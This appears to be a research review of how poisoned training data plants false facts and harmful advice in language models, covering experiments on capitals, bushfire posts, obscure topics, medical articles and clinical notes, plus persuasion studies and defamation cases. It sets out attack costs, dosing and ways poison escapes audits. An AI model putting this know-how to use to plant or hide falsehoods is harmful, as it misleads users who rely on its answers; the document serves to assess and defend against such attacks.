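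The rule's ability to correct errors explains only part of the gap. When the smallest model chose among all eight cities, the false capital still beat the true one 94.5% of the time. As in the belief tests by Zhang and colleagues, this means only that the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, the model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% for truthful models. Most of the effect had therefore disappeared before the rule was applied to all seven answers. The direct questions were sentence openings much like the planted statements, and the model seems to have learned to complete those sentences more thoroughly than it learned the false fact.

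The experiments used large amounts of false text. For the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training text, far more than an outsider could place in a pretraining set. The percentages in the results are useful for comparing direct answers with decisions, but they don't estimate what a real attack would achieve.

### Why a correct answer does not clear a model

The error can also run in the opposite direction. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a tester would have passed those facts. But those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the larger model. Two truthful models trained with different random settings disagreed in this way on only about three boards at the smaller size and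 one or two at the larger.

Scoring a direct question as right or wrong doesn't show how close the model came to answering wrongly. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead on these facts fell from 18.4 to 0.15, measured in log-probability per token. The true capital was still ahead, so the test recorded a correct answer, but a small change in the question's wording could change the result.

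In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned models about an attribute of a country's capital, such as its currency or continent, without naming the city. When the models had to name the capital first, they gave the false city's attribute on 63 of 231 questions. When they had to give only the answer, they made this error once. A tester who asked for short answers would have found almost nothing wrong, even though users who asked the model to explain its steps would have met the falsehood far more often.

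False training also caused mistakes that an auditor looking only for the planted answer would miss. Gemma-2-9B chose the planted answer 10.3 points more often but lost 26.4 points of accuracy, because some of its answers followed the true capital and others the false one, and the mixture matched a third city. General exams don't help much in detecting false training either. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower after training on false capitals, but all except 0.31 points of that loss also occurred after training on true ones.

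### The bushfire posts

Answers about capital cities are easy to score but unlike most misinformation, so Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had spread on Facebook. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported taking legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people. They had charged only 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

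Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. For comparison, they replaced those passages with corrected versions of the posts or with neutral text. They trained the model three times on each version of the text and gave each resulting model twelve requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim.

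| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve requests didn't mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Requests for a public briefing were the worst affected. The claim appeared in seven of nine answers to these requests after the misleading posts and in none after the other texts. This is troubling because people who ask for a briefing usually pass it on to others.

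Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the planted figure of 183 arrests. Others had 13, 18 or 133. An auditor who searched for 183 would have missed the other eight false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the claim. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to false assertions in 58.3% of responses when the passages gave the correct figure of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged over alleged offences led to none. An attacker could therefore plant a damaging account using only accurate numbers, and a fact-checker who compared the figures with the police report would find nothing wrong.

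A wrong number can still do harm after a model stops reproducing it exactly. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the number of people charged and applied two hypothetical rules to the replies, one requiring action above 50 and the other above 100. The true figure, 24, would trigger neither. As training continued, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But many replies gave 133 instead, which is still above both thresholds, and wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. An answer of 30 would also be wrong, but it would lead to the same decisions as 24.

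This result covers one claim in one small model, and it varied widely between runs. The three models trained on the misleading posts made 5, 2 and 8 false assertions out of 12. The model was also poor at the subject regardless of its training text, making 68 wrong decisions out of 96 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. The difference in false arrests is large enough to take seriously, but a more capable model with better knowledge of the fires might repeat the claim less often.

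### What truthful correction failed to repair

Tian and Rizoiu first tried to repair poisoned models by training them further on clean text that left out the affected countries. The models didn't give fewer false capitals afterwards. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the correct facts restored the direct answers. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, poisoned models preferred the right capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons after this training. But they chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Models that had never been poisoned chose correctly in 88.4% of games after the same training.

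The correction mostly removed the planted falsehood, with the corrected models picking the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. But their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost worthless, because they answered "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct. Before the correction, the same poisoned models had chosen correctly in 81.1 to 93.5% of games, so the correction broke a skill that the poison had left mostly intact. A developer who checked only the capitals would have concluded that the model was repaired when it was least reliable.

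Attackers on the open web usually can't replicate this experiment, because they can add false pages but can't remove the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements alongside the true ones, correction did much less damage, with accuracy in the game falling from 88.8% to 82.7%, and poisoning did not consistently make the outcome worse. The severe failure also comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Llama and Gemma, corrective training harmed the decisions of clean models as well, so we can't attribute the harm there to poisoning. The result is weak evidence that ordinary web poisoning leaves permanent damage, but it is a good reason to test repaired models on tasks as well as facts.

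Including the right information in the request was more promising. When the request explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of twelve answers from the models trained on the misleading posts said there had been arrests for arson, although three still gave a wrong number. Retrieval from reliable documents might have a similar effect for real users, at least on questions that prompt the system to look something up.

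### How far chatbots move people's opinions

In the game, a fixed rule made the decision, but people can doubt, ignore or forget an answer. The largest experiments on how they respond are about political persuasion, and two of them appeared in Science and Nature in December 2025.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after discussing one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them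 by 10.60 points.

The effect faded but didn't disappear. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of it remained, or roughly four points.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025), more than 2,000 US adults talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. After about six minutes, the chatbot arguing for Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to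 a summary of the study. David Rand, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that the US shift was "not a huge effect".

Neither study measured poisoning. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and the models spent several minutes making a case and answering objections. A poisoned model that has learned one false claim would usually mention it in passing, or not at all. According to Nature Asia, participants in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question gets no such warning and may be less on guard. The sustained persuasion makes the published effects too large as an estimate for poisoning, but the warning may make them too small, so they can't serve even as an upper limit.

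In the Science study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. A single slanted answer that argues a case, as that message did, might therefore have much of the effect of a full conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two US studies that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so an attacker wouldn't gain much by having a model tailor its answers to each user.

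The quantity of information mattered more. Across the persuasion strategies they compared, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. By that measure, one planted claim would barely change a political opinion, and an attacker would need a model that produced many claims on the same side. Those claims would not all have to be false. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and the most misinformation, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth. Accuracy may fall because a model made to produce more factual claims starts to run out of true ones.

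### From an opinion to an act

When support shifts by an average of four points on a scale, most people will move from strong support to slightly weaker support and vote as they would have anyway, so the shift doesn't mean that four people in a hundred will vote differently. The people who change their votes were already close to undecided, so the same average shift could decide a close election without affecting the result of a safe one.

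When a decision depends on a single fact, such as the largest safe dose of a medicine, one false claim is enough to change what someone does. The value of a could therefore be much higher for these decisions than for political opinions, where each claim has a small effect. The experiments on persuasion don't measure a for decisions of this kind.

Whether people check an answer depends partly on what it tells them, and false reassurance is harder to catch than a false alarm because it gives them nothing to do. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco who entered her mother's symptoms into ChatGPT after the mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of a dangerous rise in blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it isn't evidence of how often such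 advice is right. If the warning had been false, a normal reading might have exposed the mistake. But if a poisoned model had blamed the symptom on tiredness, as the family already did, the mother would have had no reason to take a reading.

Two attacks that reach the same number of people can differ in how many act on the altered answer, depending on whether those people can first check it with a doctor, a lawyer or a colleague. People often ask health questions when a doctor may be hard to reach. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT in the US take place outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages about health a week come from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

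## Facts that few people ask about

Obscure facts are easy to falsify, but the damage is usually limited because few people ask about them. If only a handful of web pages give a small company's founding year, a few planted pages can outnumber them, but hardly anyone will ask a chatbot for the year. In the formula for expected harm, obscurity raises p and s but lowers Q, and the drop in Q can be far larger than the other two changes.

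### Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, measured how much easier it is to poison a model's knowledge of obscure facts than of well-known ones. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with a well-known and an obscure topic from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They used Google search frequency and Wikipedia page views to judge how well known each topic was. They then altered a single detail, such as a date, place or name, in true articles about each topic. In one example, they changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990 and left the rest of the text correct.

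They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on these altered texts and asked it repeatedly about the changed detail. With 200 poisoned samples, the share of wrong answers rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and by 53.6 points for obscure ones. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer samples for the same damage. They were still more affected than well-known topics when poisoned samples made up only 1 or 2% of the fine-tuning data.

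General tests would hardly have revealed the change. After training on 250 poisoned samples about well-known topics, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.1. None of its scores on the five benchmarks that Peng and colleagues used fell by as much as two points, and the same was true of a version with 70 billion parameters.

Peng and colleagues' main explanation is redundancy. Nvidia appears so often in pretraining data that a model may store the same facts about it in many overlapping sets of weights, so some copies survive when poisoning damages others. The model would have fewer copies of a fact about Lattice. Peng and colleagues also suggest that a well-known topic's many links to related ones, such as Nvidia's to graphics cards and gaming, help the model recover the right answer.

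If the redundancy explanation is right, smaller models should be easier to poison, and they were. For well-known topics, the increase in errors was 37% larger in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models about ten times their size. For obscure topics, it was 64% larger. Models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run also did worse than the originals, by 18% on well-known topics and 26% on obscure ones. Peng and colleagues present redundancy as a hypothesis, and these results fit it but don't prove it, because large and small models differ in other ways too.

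They fine-tuned finished models and did not pretrain any, so the poison was among the last things the models learned. Even at 1%, it was a far larger share of the data than an outsider could plant on the web. We can't infer from the 200 samples how many web pages an attacker would need. The comparison between well-known and obscure topics is more useful, although pretraining might change that result as well.

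Even if the comparison holds, obscure facts are usually poor targets. Suppose people ask chatbots for Nvidia's founding year 10,000 times a month and for Lattice's ten times. At the rates above, poisoning would add 3,490 wrong answers for Nvidia and about five for Lattice. An attacker who chooses Lattice makes each answer about one and a half times as likely to be wrong, but the question is asked 99.9% less often.

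A falsehood about an obscure topic is also less likely to spread to other topics. When errors about Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about its rival AMD rose by about 15. For obscure topics, errors about related subjects rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the topic itself rose by about 65.

### Why 250 documents may not overturn a familiar fact

Facts that many documents support seem to resist poisoning unless a large share of what the model reads about them is false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 subjects. They used the kind of facts found in quizzes and schoolbooks and varied the share of the text that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the animal that runs fastest, or "ball" instead of "puck" for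 what hockey players hit.

| Share of the text giving the false answer | Responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Another 25 to 35% of responses typically matched neither answer. So with equal amounts of true and false text, the false answer was not clearly more common than the true one.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can install a trigger regardless of how much clean text surrounds them, perhaps because the two studies measured poison differently. Souly and colleagues measured it as a share of all the training text, while Churina and colleagues measured it as a share of the text about particular facts. A random trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. With a false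 claim about cheetahs, the model also trains on all the pages that describe cheetahs correctly. This explanation is an inference, since neither experiment compared the two kinds of poison.

If it is correct, what matters for a false fact is d / (d + n), where d is the number of planted documents and n is the number of true ones. For 250 planted documents of similar length to the true ones, the share falls quickly as n grows:

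| True documents about the fact | Share that is false |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 2,250 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% |

By this reckoning, 250 documents would probably overturn a fact that appears in ten other documents but would hardly affect one that appears in 100,000. To supply half the text about the second fact, an attacker would have to get another 100,000 documents past the crawler and the filters.

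The percentages from Churina and colleagues may not apply to ordinary pretraining. Their models had already learned the true answers and were then trained only on text about the tested facts. Churina and colleagues argue that false statements "need not dominate the data" to displace what a model has learned. They also found that answers tended to flip abruptly during training after long periods of stability, so a model could pass a threshold that the table doesn't show.

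They also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised facts or facts tied to a particular time, which seems to conflict with the findings of Peng and colleagues. One possible reason is that the experiment used the same mixture of true and false text for every fact, so common facts lost their usual advantage of appearing more often. Even the specialised questions covered subjects such as school chemistry, which are far better documented than Lattice Semiconductor. The two studies may therefore be compatible, but only the one by Peng and colleagues directly supports the claim that obscure facts are easier to falsify.

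Models trained on poisoned English data also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, but they were more likely to give an unclear answer than the planted false one.

### Data voids

An obscure subject can become popular overnight, and then the small audience no longer limits the harm. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes this problem in search engines. A data void is a search term for which relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". The paper's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. The first page of results was mostly automatically generated weather and property pages. Bing recorded only a few searches for it in February 2018, and Golebiewski and boyd suspected those were their own. Anyone could easily have put a new page about the community near the top of the results, but almost nobody would have seen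 it.

Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, was just as obscure until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People suddenly searched for its name, and manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline reporting that far-right media blamed Antifa. Search results cut the headline short, so readers saw the accusation without its source. Most voids are harmless until an event like this leads many people to search for the same term, according to the summary of a longer 2019 report, also titled *Data voids*.

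Manipulators can also get people to search for an unusual phrase by mentioning it on talk radio or in a Wikipedia article. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a Wikipedia article had prompted him to search for a phrase about crimes by Black people against white people. Golebiewski and boyd say that hardly anyone outside white supremacist groups made web pages using that phrase, and the first site Roof opened belonged to such a group. Roof's account of his own motives is weak evidence of what caused the murders, but if it is even partly true, a search term with a tiny audience contributed to nine deaths.

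Training-data poisoning is too slow to exploit breaking news, so an attacker has to plant the text before the subject becomes popular. A false story about a town councillor might lie unused in a model for a year, then reach many people when the councillor runs for national office. By then, chatbots with web search would find plenty of newer coverage, which should weaken the effect. Still, an assessor should estimate Q from how many people will ask over the whole time the model is in use, not on the day of the attack.

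Golebiewski and boyd argue that closing a data void requires publishing reliable material on the subject, because new bad pages can replace any that are removed. The same should be true of training data. If a subject has ten accurate documents and 250 false ones, adding 240 accurate documents would cut the false share from 96% to 50%.

### The hot dog champion and the invented eye disease

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a made-up article on his own website, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited a recent South Dakota contest that had never taken place. The claim was so obscure that no other page contradicted it. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked.

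Germain's false web page got into AI answers through retrieval. It appeared there within a day, which is too little time to collect a page, pretrain a model on it and release the model. When his interviewer searched for another of his inventions, a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, Google's AI summary drew on his website. The test therefore shows how easily a false page can get into an answer, but it provides no evidence about what models learn in training.

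Germain's example also shows why poisoning a subject that few people ask about is unlikely to do much harm. Google's data on search interest in the topic was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Hardly anyone would have asked about it before Germain published his story.

When the Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published a rival ranking with herself at the top, the AI answer still named Germain. Germain thinks his claim had more support online by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. An article that debunks a claim can still add to the number of pages that mention it.

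It is harder to tell how chatbots came to repeat claims about bixonimania, an invented eye disease, but the dates offer some evidence. Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team began posting blog entries and preprints about it in early 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

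Those first answers more likely came from retrieval than from training. They appeared only weeks or a few months after the posts, which leaves very little time for a crawl, pretraining, post-training and release. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The source of later answers is less clear, because models released in 2025 or 2026 could have learned the word from a web crawl. Some answers may have come from both training and retrieval.

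A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. In Osmanovic Thunström's interpretation, which she gave to Scientific American, this made language models treat the disease as more credible. She didn't describe a test that separated the citation's effect from other causes. Still, the case suggests that planted text can gain support without further work by the attacker. A filter that would reject an absurd preprint might accept a journal article that repeats its claim.

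Some AI answers mentioned bixonimania in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so it also reached people who had never heard of it. An assessor who estimated Q by counting questions that contain the word "bixonimania" would miss these users. But because it came after more likely conditions, only a small share of people with sore eyes would have been told about it. Most of them would have lost little, perhaps the price of an unnecessary pair of blue-light glasses.

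### False accusations against private people

An accusation that only a few people read can ruin someone's life if those readers include an employer, a landlord or a family court judge. Lawsuits over AI errors give some idea of the harm, but none is known to involve poisoning, and most of the people who have sued are better known than the people at greatest risk.

James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges that Google said in May 2025 that Keene was serving a life sentence, and later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. One answer cited a Wikipedia article that, according to the complaint, contained no such statement. When asked about his net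 worth, Google allegedly answered that the name referred to a criminal. Keene says the false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. A judge has allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene hasn't proved the allegations.

Other people and businesses have brought similar cases. A Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling (Jacqueline So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). In July 2026, Google lost a bid to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) treats Starbuck's case as one of hallucination.

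A system can produce a false accusation from accurate sources by merging true facts about different people or businesses into one account. Forrester (2026) calls this entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. It may have happened to Keene, since the television series based on his story also portrays a suspected serial killer. An assessor who finds a false accusation in a chatbot's answers therefore shouldn't assume that someone planted it.

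A deliberate attack on a private person could do more damage than these errors. Very little text may exist about a primary school teacher, for example, so planted pages could supply most of what a model learns about her. People who look up a teacher are usually trying to decide something about them. Suppose 20 people a year ask a chatbot about her, half of them get a false accusation of theft, and half of those act on it. Five people might then refuse her a job, a flat or a loan. The formula doesn't count the added harm of all five decisions falling on one person instead of five different people.

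Keene could see the answers about himself, complain and hire lawyers. The teacher might never learn why her applications failed, because the accusation would appear only in other people's conversations. Even if she found out, she would have to persuade each developer to block or correct the answer.

Several things make such an attack less likely to succeed. Many people share a name, so the model may not connect the accusation with the right person. Some chatbots decline to discuss private individuals. If the chatbot searches the web, genuine pages about the teacher may contradict the planted ones. An assessor should test how the model responds to realistic questions, such as a request to check a job applicant's background, before judging how severe the attack is.

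### Rare questions with dangerous answers

A false answer about a rare combination of medicines could reach very few people and still kill some of them. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a question asked in one of every billion health messages would come up about 48 times a year. If poisoning made half the answers wrong and a quarter of the people who got wrong answers followed them, six people would take a dangerous combination. A false claim about a common cold remedy might reach a thousand times as many people and cause headaches at worst.

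These numbers are invented, and they don't account for pharmacists or doctors' prescribing software, which may stop the combination before the patient takes it. The model might also have got some of these answers wrong without poisoned training data. But six poisoned patients a year, scattered across several countries, might never lead anyone to suspect the chatbot.

The audience can be even smaller if the reader has enough power. An adviser might ask a chatbot which militia controls a remote border village and copy the answer into a briefing for a defence minister, who may not know it came from a chatbot. Here Q is one, but a wrong answer could contribute to an attack on the wrong people.

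The expected harm is usually still low. The attack would work only if the attacker guessed the question months in advance, the adviser put it to a poisoned model, and nobody else in the ministry knew the right answer. Governments also have other sources for such decisions. The risk is higher for officials who work alone on obscure matters, such as an engineer checking the pressure limit of an old valve or an immigration officer checking the customs of a small religious group. These examples are based on reasoning, not recorded incidents. Assessors should therefore consider who is likely to need an obscure fact as well as how many people will.

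### Thousands of small falsehoods

An attacker who plants many obscure falsehoods can make up for the small audience of each one. If people ask a model about each of 10,000 poisoned facts ten times a year, and half its answers are wrong, it will give 50,000 false answers a year. If each falsehood accuses a different private person, the total harm could exceed that of a single widely read lie.

Some evidence suggests that an attacker with a fixed number of documents would cause more errors by spreading them across many facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Qwen3-8B showed a false belief 8% of the time with one document per fact and 28% of the time with 100. Suppose the same rates apply to training data, an attacker can get 10,000 documents into it, and people ask about each fact 100 times a year. One document on each of 10,000 facts would then cause about 80,000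 errors a year, while 100 documents on each of 100 facts would cause about 2,800.

| How the attacker uses 10,000 documents | False answers a year |
|---|---|
| 100 documents on each of 100 facts | 100 × 100 × 0.28 = 2,800 |
| One document on each of 10,000 facts | 10,000 × 100 × 0.08 = 80,000 |

The real difference is probably smaller. The rates come from fine-tuning, but a single document may have almost no effect among the billions in a pretraining set. Some of the 8% might have occurred without the poison. An attacker would also run out of facts that people ask about, since most obscure facts get far fewer than 100 questions a year.

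Thousands of falsehoods about obscure topics would do roughly the sum of their separate harms, because they wouldn't reinforce one another much. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, poisoning a well-known topic together with a related one increased the damage, but poisoning an obscure topic together with related ones did not.

Falsehoods planted in a model are easier to detect when they have something in common. Suppose a model has learned 10,000 unrelated falsehoods among 100 million facts. An auditor who checked 1,000 facts at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any. But unrelated falsehoods do little except make the model less reliable. An attacker who wants to change how people see a region's history or an ethnic group has to make the falsehoods support the same view, as propaganda operations such as the pro-Russian Pravda network do. A specialist in the subject might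 then notice the pattern after a few dozen questions.

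## Health advice and code that many people rely on

Even a very rare false answer can harm many people when it concerns a subject people ask about every day. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. Suppose each of them gets one answer, and poisoning puts a false statement into one answer in 100,000. That makes 400 false answers a day, or 146,000 a year. If one reader in a hundred acts on the false statement, that is 1,460 people a year. By comparison, a model that always gets Lattice Semiconductor's founding year wrong gives only 120 wrong answers a year if people ask for it ten times a month.

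Code reaches people differently from health advice, because a developer may ask for a function once and then ship it in a program that thousands of people run. For both, the training data contains far more correct material than it does for an obscure fact, which should make poisoning less likely to work.

### False medical articles in The Pile

In the best-known test of this in medicine, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

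According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often in the training data, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. There would therefore be less true text to counter a false claim about a particular drug than one about depression, and the drug claim could be just as dangerous.

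Most mentions came from PubMed, the US government's collection of medical papers, which outsiders can't easily alter, but Common Crawl also supplied a significant share. Alber and colleagues classed each part of The Pile as "stable" or "vulnerable" by whether anyone had vetted it. They counted Wikipedia as stable, though they noted that a well-timed edit could still end up in the training data. They may therefore have understated how much of the medical text an attacker could reach.

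A research team at NYU Langone, a hospital system, had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics per field, or 50,000 per field, for less than $100. The other topics served as controls. NYU Langone gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

Alber and colleagues then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, one clean and six poisoned. False articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of each poisoned model's training text. At 1%, the false text comes to about 314 million tokens, but the 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million, so the model must have been trained on each article roughly ten times. To test the models, the researchers had them complete sentences that began with, for example, the name of a disease followed by "risks" or "treatment". Reviewers read hundreds of the resulting passages and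 judged whether they could cause harm. The poisoned models wrote harmful text more often than the clean model about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

The most quoted result comes from a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, and a much smaller amount of false text about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as reporting that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information.

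The increase is probably 4.8 percentage points, because a relative increase of 4.8%, from about 6.7% to 7%, would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. If so, and if the 4.8 and 7% figures describe the same test, the clean model already gave harmful answers 2 or 3% of the time, and the poison caused only the rest.

The evidence for this increase is also fairly weak. In a summary for doctors, Carew gives its P value as 0.038, so if the poison had no effect, about one experiment in 26 would still show a difference this large. The dose was the lowest at which Alber and colleagues found a significant increase.

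### From a small test model to a chatbot

Alber and colleagues poisoned only models that they trained themselves, according to the supplement, although NYU Langone's account describes misinformation going into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4". TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles for their 4-billion-parameter model, and Llama 2 had about 20 times as much training text, so the estimate assumes that an attacker needs to poison the same share of the text at any model size. The estimate could be too high if large models learn more from each document, or too low if misinformation is less likely to override well-documented facts in large models.

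The $5 also pays only for the writing. In tests by Graf and colleagues, filters kept 5.5% of web pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish about 36,000 articles, and have a crawler collect them all, to get 2,000 into the training data. Polished medical prose in English would probably pass the filters more often than the average page.

Post-training is the biggest uncertainty. Alber and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions and that completed sentence fragments instead of answering patients' questions. Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, but Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted through post-training. It is therefore unclear whether the 4.8-point increase would be much smaller in a finished chatbot.

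Alber and colleagues tried three remedies, and none significantly reduced harmful answers. They put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine before each prompt, supplied the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions can't make much use of an instruction or abstract placed before the question. According to the paper's supplement, the results might differ for instruction-tuned models. Tian and Rizoiu had more success when they put the correct explanation in the request, at least for claims about the bushfires.

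### Checking answers against known medical facts

A fourth remedy checks what the model writes without changing the model. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "this drug may treat that disease". Their graph contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships between them. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements of the same form, and a program searched the graph for each one. If a statement had no match, the program flagged the passage as potentially harmful.

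The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply two others that the paper's abstract doesn't report: about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

Harmful answers would be far rarer in practice. If they made up 7% of a model's output, the same check would give these results for every 1,000 answers:

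| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 64 |
| Harmless | 930 | about 525 |

Only about one flagged answer in nine would be harmful. If a hospital sent every flagged answer to a doctor, the doctor would have to check more than half of what the model wrote. A company that blocked flagged answers would withhold most of its good advice. The method may still help if a better graph reduces the false alarms, many of which probably come from true facts missing from the current graph.

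### Poisoned advice about real patients

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested much larger models, including GPT-4o, on notes about real patients. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 notes from a Boston hospital's intensive care units, paired with either sound or harmful advice. They then asked each model whether to give 200 other patients a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe them and which tests to order.

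| Model | Recommends the vaccine (clean → poisoned) | Recommends a dangerous drug combination | Recommends an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

These changes are far larger than the 4.8 points in the vaccine experiment, but the attacker also needs far more control. Yang and colleagues found that the attack needed a large share of poisoned examples, and that its effect on recommendations for X-rays and CT scans levelled off only at about 75%. An attacker couldn't poison that many examples by posting on the web, and would have to be an insider or a company that sells or gives away a medical model it has tampered with.

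Some models also gave strange advice without being poisoned. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients, while GPT-4 recommended it to all of them. So a model's advice against vaccination isn't enough to show that someone poisoned it.

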